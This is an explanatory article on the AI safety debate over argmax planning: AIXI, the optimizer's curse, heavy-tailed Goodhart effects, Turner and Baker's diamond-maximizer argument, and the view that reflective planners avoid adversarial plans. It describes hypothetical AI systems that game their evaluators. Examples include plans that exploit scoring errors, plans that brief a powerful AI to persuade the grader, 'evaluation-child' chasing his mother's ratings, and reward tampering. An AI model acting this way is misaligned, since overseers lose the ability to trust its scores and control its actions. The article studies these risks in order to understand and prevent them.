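# Searching over all possible plans: why it is dangerous, and whether limited planners avoid the danger

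## What it means to search over all plans

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing what to do by predicting where different courses of action would lead. A chess program plans when it looks several moves ahead, and so does a delivery company's software when it compares routes. Most planning programs produce some candidate plans, predict the results of each, score them, and carry out the one with the best score. Some AI safety researchers argue that this becomes dangerous as the search widens, because a wide enough search will find plans that score very highly because of a mistake in the scoring. People plan too, but they usually consider only a few options before acting. Whether that habit protects them, and whether it would protect a machine, is disputed.

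### Plans, scores and the size of the space

A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent (a person, a robot, a program) could carry out, or a rule that determines which action it takes in each circumstance. The plan space is the set of all plans available to the agent, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and 10^20 twenty-step plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to score all the twenty-step plans, and about 30,000 years if the plans were one step longer.

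The number of rules grows even faster. Suppose the agent makes one of two possible observations after each action. A rule must then name an action for every series of observations the agent might have made so far. Over twenty steps there are 1,048,575 such series, so there are 10^1,048,575 different rules.

The evaluator is whatever assigns a score to a plan. It may be a formula, a trained model, a person reading proposals, or some part of the agent itself; many writers on the subject call it a grader. "Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option with the highest score. If P is the plan space and S(p) is the score of plan p, an argmax planner picks

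p* = argmax S(p), over all p in P.

"Argmax planning" in this debate means doing that literally: scoring every plan in the space and taking the top one.

### Worth, estimate and tampering

Imagine that a city asks a planning program to clean up its river. A plan's true worth is how clean the river would be if the city carried it out. The program's evaluator can't measure that, so it estimates it by averaging the pollution readings that a model predicts at three monitoring stations. This estimate is decent for most plans. But a plan that moves every factory's waste pipe to just below the last station would get a nearly perfect score and leave the lower river heavily polluted.

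An adversarial plan is one that scores very high because it triggers an error in the evaluator, but is bad by the standard the evaluator's designers had in mind. Despite the name, nobody needs to have designed it. It is already in the space of possible plans, so a search over all plans will include it.

Tampering is a different problem. A program tampers when it changes the evaluator through its actions in the world, for example by breaking into the city's computers and overwriting the scores, or by bribing the official in charge. The waste-pipe plan leaves the scoring rule as the city wrote it, and the error is there before anybody has moved a pipe. The same error could occur even if the evaluator were a mathematical function inside the planner, with no sensor to cover up and no official to bribe. The argument against searching all plans is about errors of this sort, so it would stand even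 if tampering were impossible.

Suppose a person scores the plans by reading them, and one plan contains an argument so persuasive that the reader gives it full marks. This counts as an error in the estimate, even though the plan has affected the reader, because reading the plan was enough to produce the wrong score without anyone carrying it out.

### AIXI, the agent that searches everything

The standard model of unlimited search is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards up to some horizon, the last cycle it takes into account. It doesn't initially know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that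 a computer program could generate.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, put the whole agent into one line. In lighter notation, AIXI finds

argmax over p of Σ 2^(−length of q) · V(p, q), summing over q,

and takes the first action of the winning p. Here p runs over every policy, meaning every rule from histories to actions, that agrees with what the agent has done so far. The sum runs over every program q that would have produced the observations and rewards the agent has received. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in world q between now and the horizon. In the vocabulary of this debate the policies are the plans and the weighted sum is the evaluator. After acting, AIXI receives a new observation and reward, drops the programs that predicted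 something different, and runs the whole calculation again.

Nobody can build this agent, because it has to sum over all the worlds it might be in, and no computer can calculate that sum exactly, however long it runs. If the agent knew its world exactly, it could in principle check every possible behavior, since finitely many actions and observations and a finite horizon allow only finitely many behaviors. Hutter therefore also defined a cut-down version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run within time t. Its computing time is of the order of t · 2^l, which for 100-bit programs is about 10^30 times t. Limited computing power doesn't make a search selective, since AIXItl has finite resources and still goes through every program within its bounds.

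Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treat AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They call it optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity, but another agent may do better in a particular world. Hutter gives an example with two worlds. In one, opening with action 1 brings full reward forever and opening with action 0 brings none; in the other, the reverse is true. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find a plan that is safe in both, however long it searches. Exhaustive search removes the risk of overlooking a plan, but the scores it compares are still estimates.

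The reward signal is not essential to the design. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions (rules that assign a number to each possible course of events), so the same search over all plans can serve goals unrelated to a reward signal. Much of the worry about AIXI has been about tampering. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), for instance, lists seizing control of the reward signal among the problems AIXI illustrates. But the argument about adversarial plans depends only on the search, so it still applies when there is no reward signal to seize.

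As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. Recent extensions of the theory address this. AIXI's definition ignores the time and computation that thinking takes, and AIXI never weighs whether scoring every plan is a sensible way to choose. A reflective planner would, because it predicts the results of its own ways of thinking and chooses among them.

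### Why study an agent nobody can build?

Theorists study planners that search over all plans partly because doing so forces them to state the problem. The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* makes the case with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, since one move does not follow necessarily from another the way steps in arithmetic do. He lacked the idea of a search tree, which Claude Shannon used in 1950 to describe a perfect player that examines every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run that player, and Shannon then turned to practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion. Still, someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with infinite computing power does not yet know what a practical program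 is supposed to approximate.

The article acknowledges that because nobody can run the code, mistakes that a test would have caught go unnoticed, and that it is easy to simplify away what one wanted to understand. Critics of argmax planning think something like this happened when theorists treated exhaustive search as the ideal that real planners strive toward, and so took on a problem that comes from the idealization.

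Exhaustive search also seems like common sense. If a planner has scored five plans and can score a sixth with no extra effort, it seems to have no reason not to, since it can ignore the sixth if it turns out worse. The same reasoning applies to each further plan, until the planner has scored them all.

This reasoning holds if the planner knows each plan's true worth, since the best of six plans is never worse than the best of five of them. It can fail if the planner has only estimates. Suppose the best of the five plans scores 65 and is worth 65, while the sixth scores 90 but is worth −40. The planner picks the sixth and ends up 105 points worse off than if it had never been offered that plan. It was free to decline, but it had only the incorrect score to judge by. In the milder everyday form of this problem, called the optimizer's curse, the top-rated option tends to be somewhat overrated.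 The common-sense view does little harm in ordinary choices among ordinary plans. The argument is about what happens when there are 10^20 or more plans to choose from.

### Planners with limits

A bounded planner has limited time and computation and considers only some of the plans open to it. Every planner that has ever existed is bounded. The classic account comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he coined the term "bounded rationality" for his alternative to "economic man", an agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight, and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem.

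Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a less demanding procedure. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to see whether someone would pay $25,000. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, and the strategy of stopping at the first option that meets it became known as satisficing. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find. When they are scarce, either the level falls or the person keeps it and searches more widely.

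Simon's model departs from economic man in two ways, and the later dispute depends on the difference between them. The first is the stopping rule. The second is the distinction between all the alternatives open to an agent and the smaller set that it "considers". Simon noted that an agent can have the smaller set without the stopping rule and simply maximize over the alternatives it considers, which is still an argmax but over fewer plans.

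The set of plans a planner considers can be far smaller than the set of possible plans. Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. The outcome depends almost entirely on which ones a planner examines. The plan generator is the process that brings candidate plans up for evaluation. In a chess player it consists largely of experience, which brings only certain moves to mind. Simon conceded that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player examines the alternatives.

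Computer scientists later asked what the best possible limited agent would look like. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian criticized AI research for aiming mostly at programs that would reach the right answer eventually, which in chess might mean 10^50 times too late. Having a program optimize its own deliberation before each decision doesn't solve this problem, because working out what to think about also takes time, often more than the original problem. Their alternative, bounded optimality, asks for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. The designer then does the maximizing, over possible programs. The best program may be a set of shortcuts that never ranks a long list of plans.

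"Limited" can mean several things, and they bear on adversarial plans differently:

- A planner may examine fewer plans. It then has fewer chances to run into a bad one, though how many fewer depends on the generator.
- A planner may look less far ahead. Cutting the horizon from twenty steps to ten shrinks the example above from 10^20 plans to 10^10 and rules out any scheme that needs more than ten steps. But the planner now has to guess how good its position will be at the cutoff, and that guess can be wrong too.
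- A planner may use a cruder evaluator, as Shannon did when he counted pieces. This saves computation on every plan and may well add errors, so it can make matters worse. Simon's house seller is crude in another way: his scale has only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and an offer that looks miraculous gets no higher mark than one that will do.

Real planners usually combine all of these, which is one reason the argument that "people have limited minds and mostly do fine" is less conclusive than it seems.

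### How the dispute arose

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong warned that an unrestricted search through possible futures would turn up "siren worlds", which pass every inspection but are in fact terrible, and he recommended restricted searches instead. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker went further in 2022, arguing that any agent that maximizes a score over all plans is selecting for mistakes in the score, and that theorists should stop treating such agents as the ideal. Turner later added that a sensible agent would leave large parts of the plan space unsearched, as people do. Wei Dai, Rohin Shah and others had doubts. One objection was that a planner that excludes most of the space still maximizes over the rest and may find an adversarial plan there. Another was that planning may be too useful to give up. Hardly anyone in the exchange defended literal argmax planning as a safe design. They disagreed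 about whether a planner that somebody might actually build would avoid adversarial plans merely because its search is limited, without being designed to.

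## Why the best-scoring plan may exploit the evaluator's errors

Turner and Baker built their case around a machine with the simple goal of making as many diamonds as it can. They chose diamonds, which are easier to define than human happiness, to separate the problem of searching all plans from the problem of putting human values into words. They think that goals such as petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would go wrong in the same way, which suggests that the fault lies in the search and not in the goal.

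### From a vast plan space to a bad winner

The argument starts from the size of the plan space. With enough steps, a machine's possible plans include almost everything a resourceful person could do with the same equipment, plus an enormous number of things nobody would think of. In some of these plans, the machine spells out messages or builds other machines.

The evaluator's designers can check it on plans they understand, and it may work well on those, but they can't check it on 10^20 plans, most of which look nothing like the ones they tested. Turner and Baker think that for any simple scoring rule someone writes down, some plan probably gets a huge score without doing what that person intended.

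An argmax planner considers every plan, so it will find a bad plan that the evaluator overrates. It will carry out that plan if the error raises its score above those of all the sound plans, even if the evaluator is right about almost everything else.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator has three possible answers to a question. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score mixes quality (60%) with an irrelevant feature (40%) that the third answer has in abundance, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A test on typical output would mostly include the first two answers, which the score ranks correctly. But picking the highest-scoring answer always selects the third, with a quality of 0.4, while picking at random in the generator's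 usual proportions gives an average quality of 0.74.

The step from "some plan has a large error" to "that plan wins" needs the most support, because the bad plan has to outscore every good one. Turner and Baker argue that with exponentially many plans, some error is likely to be very large. A good plan's score is also limited, since a machine can only make so many diamonds, while an error may have no such limit. But this depends on the evaluator, and Turner and Baker say "probably" and offer no proof.

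### Three ways to score a diamond plan

Turner and Baker's first evaluator is a group of people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century and then write down a number. Arguments can confuse and frighten even judges this careful, and these judges have to consider every possible sequence of commands. Turner and Baker argue that some long sequence would impair all of them so badly that they would stop early and write down an enormous number.

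Wei Dai suggested that the evaluator would do better to spend the first 4,999 years slowly upgrading themselves and their AI helpers. If they were still unsure whether they could evaluate the plan safely, they would return an error code without looking at it. Turner answered that this fails unless the whole procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to grades.

In the second evaluator, a computer predicts the state of the world in 100 years and a short formula counts the diamonds. Nobody reads the plan, so including a persuasive message can't raise its score, but the score can go wrong in other ways. It may be easier to have many diamonds on the day of the count than to make diamonds that last. If the predictions contain mistakes, the search favors plans whose results the computer overestimates. The formula for "diamond" may also give its highest value to an arrangement of matter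 that its author never imagined.

The third evaluator uses the machine's learned concept of diamonds, which resembles the human one. It scores a plan by how strongly this concept responds to the predicted future. In ordinary futures, more diamonds produce a stronger response. But a search over all plans will find whatever object produces the strongest response, and that object may not be a diamond.

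Turner and Baker argue that giving the lowest possible score to anything suspicious, such as a plan that begins with writing a powerful AI, doesn't solve the original problem, because it still requires an adequate evaluator over all plans. The rule for what counts as suspicious would also have to be right about every plan.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the top score leads to disappointment even with a fairly good evaluator. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision makers whose estimates are unbiased, meaning that the estimate for any given option is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get 0. The average disappointment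 rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this holds generally. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best; they may be the same. Then

estimate(w) − worth(w) ≥ estimate(w) − worth(b) ≥ estimate(b) − worth(b).

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w has the highest estimate. The last quantity averages zero because which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates. So the average overestimate of the winner can't be negative, and it is positive whenever errors sometimes give a worse option the highest estimate.

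The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, they gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 in 2007. The curse also weakens when the estimates share their errors. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess moves all the scores together and may leave the ranking unchanged. Adversarial plans are the opposite case, because other plans don't share their errors.

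In these examples the true values are fixed. For a planner, the plans differ in worth and the scores carry some real information, so a wider search brings in better plans as well as bigger errors. Suppose a plan's true value V and its error X are independent standard normal variables, and the score is U = V + X. Half the variation in scores then comes from error, which makes this a mediocre evaluator. The average results are:

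| Plans searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 10^20 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

The true value is always half the score because V and X play identical roles in the sum, so a score of 6.9 gives no reason to credit one more than the other. With a perfect evaluator, the best of a million plans would be worth about 4.9, so the errors do lower the value of the chosen plan. The disappointment also grows as the search expands, from 1.8 to 3.4 to 6.6. But the planner still does better with every increase in the search, so refusing to look at more than 100 plans for fear of the optimizer's curse would be a mistake.

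Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the noisy estimates with prior expectations using Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. The planner then expects 3.4 from the best of a million plans, which is what it gets on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes an overlapping paper that the post's author published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

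Halving every score, however, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner carries out the same plan but expects less from it. The correction changes the choice only when the planner knows that some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and one plan scores 3 with an error variance of 1 while another scores 5 with an error variance of 9. The first is worth 3/2 = 1.5 on average and the second 5/10 = 0.5, so a planner that knows this will pick the first. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, and Turner and Baker press the same point: if the prior or the error variances are badly wrong for some plans, a search over a very wide space will find those plans. The corrected score is a better evaluator, but an argmax planner can still exploit its errors.

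### When more search makes things worse

If all errors were like those in the table, Turner and Baker's argument would fail, because the best-scoring of 10^20 plans would be excellent, though overrated. That plan might not be excellent if very large errors are more common than very large true values, or if large errors tend to come with harm.

The likely cause of a very high score depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error, meaning the parts far from the middle. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values beyond 5 standard deviations are rare and values beyond 10 are far rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as city sizes or financial market losses, extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. When value and error are both normal with the same spread, a score of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each. If the error has a heavy tail and the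 true value doesn't, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary plan with a very large error.

Suppose the true values stay the same, but the chance that an error exceeds x is now 1/x³ for any x above 1. The top-scoring plan out of a million then scores about 135 and has a true value of about 0.04. With a billion plans, the top score rises to about 1,350 but the plan's true value falls to about 0.004, so searching a thousand times as many plans leaves the planner with one closer to average.

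*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper models stronger search as raising the score a plan must exceed to be accepted, and both results assume that the error is independent of true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average over all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. The model also describes a satisficer that takes any plan above its aspiration level, so with heavy-tailed errors a satisficer with very high standards does no better than an argmax planner.

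*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an intermediate case, in which true value varies only between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail. More selection raises the true value at first and then makes no difference. With a power-law error, whose chance of exceeding x falls like a power of x, the true value rises with more selection, peaks, and then falls back to its level without selection.

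Scores also inflate faster when the errors have a heavier tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a common family of distributions, the largest of n draws grows roughly like (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 plans to a million multiplies the largest error by about 1.7 if the errors are normal (θ = 2), and by about 9 if θ = 1/2.

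*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls optimization "actively harmful" once the error's tail is heavy enough for the expected goal value to start falling. Searching further is then worse than stopping sooner, but not necessarily worse than never searching, because an independent error, however heavy its tail, only lowers the chosen plan's expected value to that of an average plan. Average plans are usually fairly harmless; a robot that moves at random, for example, falls over.

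Selection leads to disaster only if the evaluator's errors are linked to harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection increases. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so comparing good and bad plans on either measure would not reveal the problem. But worse plans have heavier-tailed errors, so very bad plans make up a growing share of the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, found another such case, in which low-value plans get the largest errors and selection pushes true value down to its minimum.

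The best-scoring plan can be bad even without heavy tails. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the top plans' true value is on average (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times their score. Majka and El-Mhamdi derived this for cases where true value varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, errors are larger than differences in true value and tend to favor bad plans. The fraction is then −1/4, and the best-scoring of a million plans scores 6.9 but has a true value of −1.7. A test on a random sample of plans would expose this evaluator, but the one in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case could pass such a test.

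El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more realistic example, in which a recommendation program learns from a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the program has already shown. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across the 100,000 settings they tried, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider respectable. The setting with the highest measure scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the true goal. The best setting for the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal.

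In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer an explanation of why a plan that exploits an error would also do harm when the objective scores outcomes. Their agent knows how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected score, so it is an argmax planner with accurate predictions. They compare it with a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A randomly wired network controlling a robot does nothing useful, but it is too incompetent to do much damage. A superintelligent robot maximizing a randomly chosen score works hard to reach whatever outcome ranks highest, and that outcome may look nothing like the present world.

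They prove that, under certain conditions, even a score based on information about the designer's wishes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. The proof assumes that the vast majority of outcomes are worth far less to people than the present one. That seems plausible for sweeping changes to the planet, but less so for a program that only plans tomorrow's delivery routes.

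To learn what kind of errors actual evaluators make, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, networks that score text as a stand-in for human judgment. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their samples, though the evidence was ambiguous for one model on random text. An automated search for high-scoring text raised scores only modestly. They think this suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they note that there are more than 10^2000 possible texts, which no search could cover, and that the errors are probably not independent of quality. They also use this dependence to explain experiments in which heavy optimization lowers true quality.

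The spread of the scores also can't show by itself whether the best-scoring plan exploits the evaluator's errors. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, without changing their order, gives every distribution a light tail but doesn't change which plan wins. An argmax planner responds only to the order, so the result depends on how true value varies with rank near the top. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines this relationship directly, with a test that gives the same answer however the scores are rescaled. It also separates whether the top ranks are misleading from how many candidates it takes before they are. That number can be large. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the correlation between score and value turns strongly negative only around the top one in four million, so the evaluator would have looked good in a test on ten thousand plans.

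### Plans that get something else to do the persuading

Suppose many plans tie for the top score because each gets the evaluator to give full marks. Some might do this directly, through their own sequence of actions. Others might involve building a powerful AI, telling it how the evaluator works, and leaving it to persuade the evaluator. Turner and Baker also argue that the plans that rely on such an AI could vastly outnumber the direct ones.

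The reason is that a method requiring fewer particular steps can be carried out by more plans. Suppose each plan has 100 steps, with 10 possible actions at each. If direct persuasion takes 60 particular steps, the other 40 can be anything, so 10^40 plans persuade directly. If building and briefing the AI takes only 40 particular steps, 10^60 plans do that. Someone choosing at random among all these plans would have about one chance in 10^20 of picking one that persuades directly.

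An AI described in a plan can affect the plan's score without being run, because the evaluator judges the plan by predicting what would happen, and a detailed prediction includes what the AI would say. In Turner and Baker's version, the plan includes a note telling the AI that it is in a hypothetical situation and will become real only if it gets a high enough grade. As a result, a plan to release a dangerous AI scores higher than any plan the evaluator's designers hoped for.

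This gives a reason to expect dangerous plans among the top scorers, whereas an evaluator error alone might only favor a useless one. It is also the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that building the AI is the shorter recipe, for which Turner and Baker give no estimate, and that the leftover steps don't interfere with it. The evaluator must also predict the AI's behavior in enough detail for the persuasion to work. Finally, the counting applies to a random choice among tied plans. If one plan scores slightly higher than the rest, an argmax planner takes it, however many lower-scoring plans are of another kind. The claim is more troubling for a satisficer, which might choose among a huge number of acceptable plans.

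### Objections

One correspondent told Turner that the argument proved too much. The counterexample was an evaluator that gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An argmax planner using this evaluator will choose the gum-chewing plan. Turner agreed, and said that Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar point months earlier. This evaluator has no errors to exploit because it is a lookup table, with no general rule that could give the wrong score to an unfamiliar plan.

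Its owner also can't learn anything new from it. Turner therefore narrowed the claim to say that nobody knows how to design a real-world argmax agent that picks a plan people wanted but could not have specified themselves. This states the argument much better, but it no longer suggests that argmax is dangerous in itself. The danger comes from combining argmax with a rule that has to extend to plans nobody has examined, and extending to such plans is also what makes a planner worth having.

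A perfect evaluator would solve the problem in theory, and Turner accepts that there are scoring functions an argmax planner could safely maximize, but he doubts that anyone will find one. He estimated about a 95% chance that people will not train an evaluator secure against a planner of comparable intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the planner. These are personal estimates, and he offers no calculation for them.

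However, the planner doesn't need a perfect evaluator, only one that never overrates a bad plan enough for it to win. The evaluator in the table of normal errors was far from perfect, and the best-scoring of 10^20 plans still turned out very well. Wei Dai's error code would help if an evaluator could recognize the plans it isn't competent to judge, since it could reject them and score the rest. Recognizing these plans may be easier than judging them correctly, but it has to work on exactly the plans that are most likely to mislead the evaluator, and neither side has shown whether it can.

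A third objection is that the evaluator's errors may not be dangerous. One critic of the essay thought it failed to distinguish tampering from errors in an evaluator inside the machine's head. The critic wrote that such errors are real but seem unrelated to dangerous acts or to how open-ended the machine's task is. A plan could score highest because of a quirk in the scoring and be gibberish.

Turner replied that the essay was never about tampering, and that open-ended tasks do make errors more likely, because more can happen and there are more plans to evaluate correctly. It is probably far harder to find a position in the video game Dota 2 that manipulates the person grading it than to find a real-world situation that does. This answers the point about open-endedness but doesn't show that the winning plan would be dangerous. Turner has elsewhere guessed that if a search over all possible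 plans picked the one a person would rate highest, the result would probably be a garbage plan that left the person twitching on the floor.

What the best-scoring plan does seems to depend on where the error is. If a string of meaningless actions confuses a reader of the plan into giving it full marks, the machine will carry out those actions. If the planner wrongly predicts that waving an arm produces a mountain of diamonds, it will wave its arm. But if the predictions are accurate and the error is in the formula or learned concept that scores the predicted future, the machine gets its high score only by bringing that future about. If that future requires converting a great deal of matter into something that merely resembles diamond, the winning plan must be able to do it.

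## The view that a reflective planner avoids dangerous plans

Wei Dai gave a practical reason for keeping argmax. If one company builds an AI that searches as hard as it can for the highest-scoring plan, and another builds one that searches less hard, the first should win a fair competition. Safety researchers would then do better to make argmax safe than to give it up. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that scores every plan has to score the ones that would fool it, so it uses some of its computing power finding these plans and some more defending itself against them. Turner thought it wiser to "close off large parts of the search space" and let the agent choose which plans to think about next and for how long.

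In this proposal, the agent is a reflective planner, so its own thinking is one of the things it plans. Turner and Charles Foster, who gave feedback on the essays and joined the discussion of them, believe that a capable agent of this kind would mostly avoid adversarial plans on its own, without needing a designer to list them or a perfect evaluator to catch them.

### Two children

Turner explains the idea with a parable about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can change his motives to make him either "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well.

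At first the two versions of the boy act alike. Later, evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that, without realizing it, she rates a plan slightly higher if it puts him near the gym. So he does a bit less schoolwork and spends more time there. Years later, when he is far more intelligent, he works out in detail how she arrives at her ratings. He finds that his model of her gives 10 million to a plan to draw a certain series of scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, whereas a good day at school gets 8 or 9. By then his plans have nothing to do with school. He hasn't tampered with anything, since the rating comes from his own model of his mother.

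Value-child could discover the scribbles too, but he would have no use for them. He predicts that he would get no work done on a day of scribbling, and a rating of 10 million doesn't make up for that.

In a longer story, Turner follows value-child through his first morning with his new motives. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he keeps listening, he will still be thinking about the game in math class and will daydream. To avoid starting that train of thought, he asks one of them about problem three of the homework and starts walking away. Nobody has told him to avoid conversations about Fortnite, and he has no exact definition of hard work.

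One reader asked how the mother is supposed to make her son care about working hard. Turner didn't know how to do it perfectly, but argued that it must be possible because some people do care about it. He suggested giving the boy candy and praise while he is working, and telling him what they are for. The parable assumes she succeeds, and is about the difference between the two motives.

That assumption matters a lot, because reflection alone doesn't distinguish the children. Evaluation-child can predict the results of his own thinking just as well. If he foresees that studying his mother's weaknesses will lead him to a plan that fools her, he has a reason to study them.

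### Attack and defense in the same machine

Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle, a rule of thumb from earlier work on AI alignment. It says that designers should not build a computation that tries to hurt them and then build another to stop it. Even if the second computation works, they have wasted computing power.

Argmax planning breaks this rule whenever the evaluator has errors. For example, the city that wanted a clean river got a plan to move the factories' waste pipes below the last monitoring station. The city could add a station further down, but the search would then favor pipes that end below the new one. If the city bans moving pipes, the search may find plans that release the waste at hours when the stations take no readings. The city's staff have to think of every loophole before the search finds it, which gets harder as the search improves.

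Turner imagines using the same design himself. If he ran an argmax over his own evaluations, he would have to consider the most terrifying "basilisks" possible (ideas that harm whoever thinks about them) and rate none of them unusually highly. He would need to strengthen his judgment against thoughts he had no reason to think.

This is a good argument against adding such a conflict on purpose. But it doesn't show that a planner with sensible motives is free of conflict, and Turner acknowledges one way it might not be. Suppose a person likes luxury and also wants to help others. Their taste for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop, and they think of the purchase as stimulating the economy because that makes the plan appeal to their wish to help. This is motivated reasoning, and it amounts to one part of a mind feeding another part an adversarial plan. Turner expects it to disappear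 once an agent is intelligent enough to reconcile its motives, though he doesn't describe how it would do so.

### Choosing a way to think

*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) presents the main argument for this view, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamonds. The machine chooses actions by predicting how many diamonds will result, and it can choose how to search for plans in the same way. It might look for improvements to its method of making diamonds, or it might explore plans in which it simulates hostile superintelligences, which would try to trick it into believing that such a plan produces an enormous number of diamonds. It predicts that the second search would leave it with few diamonds, since being tricked doesn't produce any, so it chooses the first.

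Foster reached the same conclusion by imagining what a programmer would see on pausing an argmax planner mid-search. The program computes what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it generated plans by one method rather than another. If it did, it would find that listing every plan and taking the top scorer leads to a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would reject the method as harmful to its own interests. Foster guessed that a future language model might only need to read an article about the optimizer's curse to understand this.

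The argument is appealing mainly because the agent doesn't have to recognize adversarial plans, which are the plans it is worst at judging. It can instead predict that a method of choosing plans will go wrong, which can be much easier. For example, someone who regrets what they buy when they shop for food hungry can learn to eat first without knowing which items would have tempted them.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that one plan in a million is adversarial and is worth −100. It always scores slightly above the best sound plan in the search, so the size of its score doesn't give it away. The evaluator scores all other plans correctly, and their worth follows a standard normal distribution. The average results are:

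| Plans searched | Chance of meeting an adversarial plan | Average worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 63% | −61 |

An agent that knows these figures will pick the search of 1,000 plans, even though it couldn't tell an adversarial plan from a sound one. This choice gives up some excellent plans, but it is right by the agent's own standard.

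But the agent has to know how common adversarial plans are. If it believes the rate is one in a billion, it will expect the best of a million plans to be worth 4.8 on average and will choose that search over any in the table, but it will actually get −61. The agent uses the same fallible judgment to predict how well methods will work as it does to evaluate plans, so it can make errors in the same direction. The reflective planner still has fewer things to get right than an argmax planner, which must avoid serious errors on every one of 10^20 plans. It has to compare perhaps a few dozen ways of searching, many of which it can try out on a small scale first.

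The argument is also a reply to an objection that Turner reports from a private discussion. The other person said that knowing about the optimizer's curse changes nothing, because an agent should still choose the plan with the highest predicted value. That is true once the set of plans is fixed. Smith and Winkler's correction, for example, can lower every score without changing the ranking. Turner replied that a small error is different from the largest possible error. An agent with some understanding of its own judgment can arrange to consider plans that it is less likely to misjudge.

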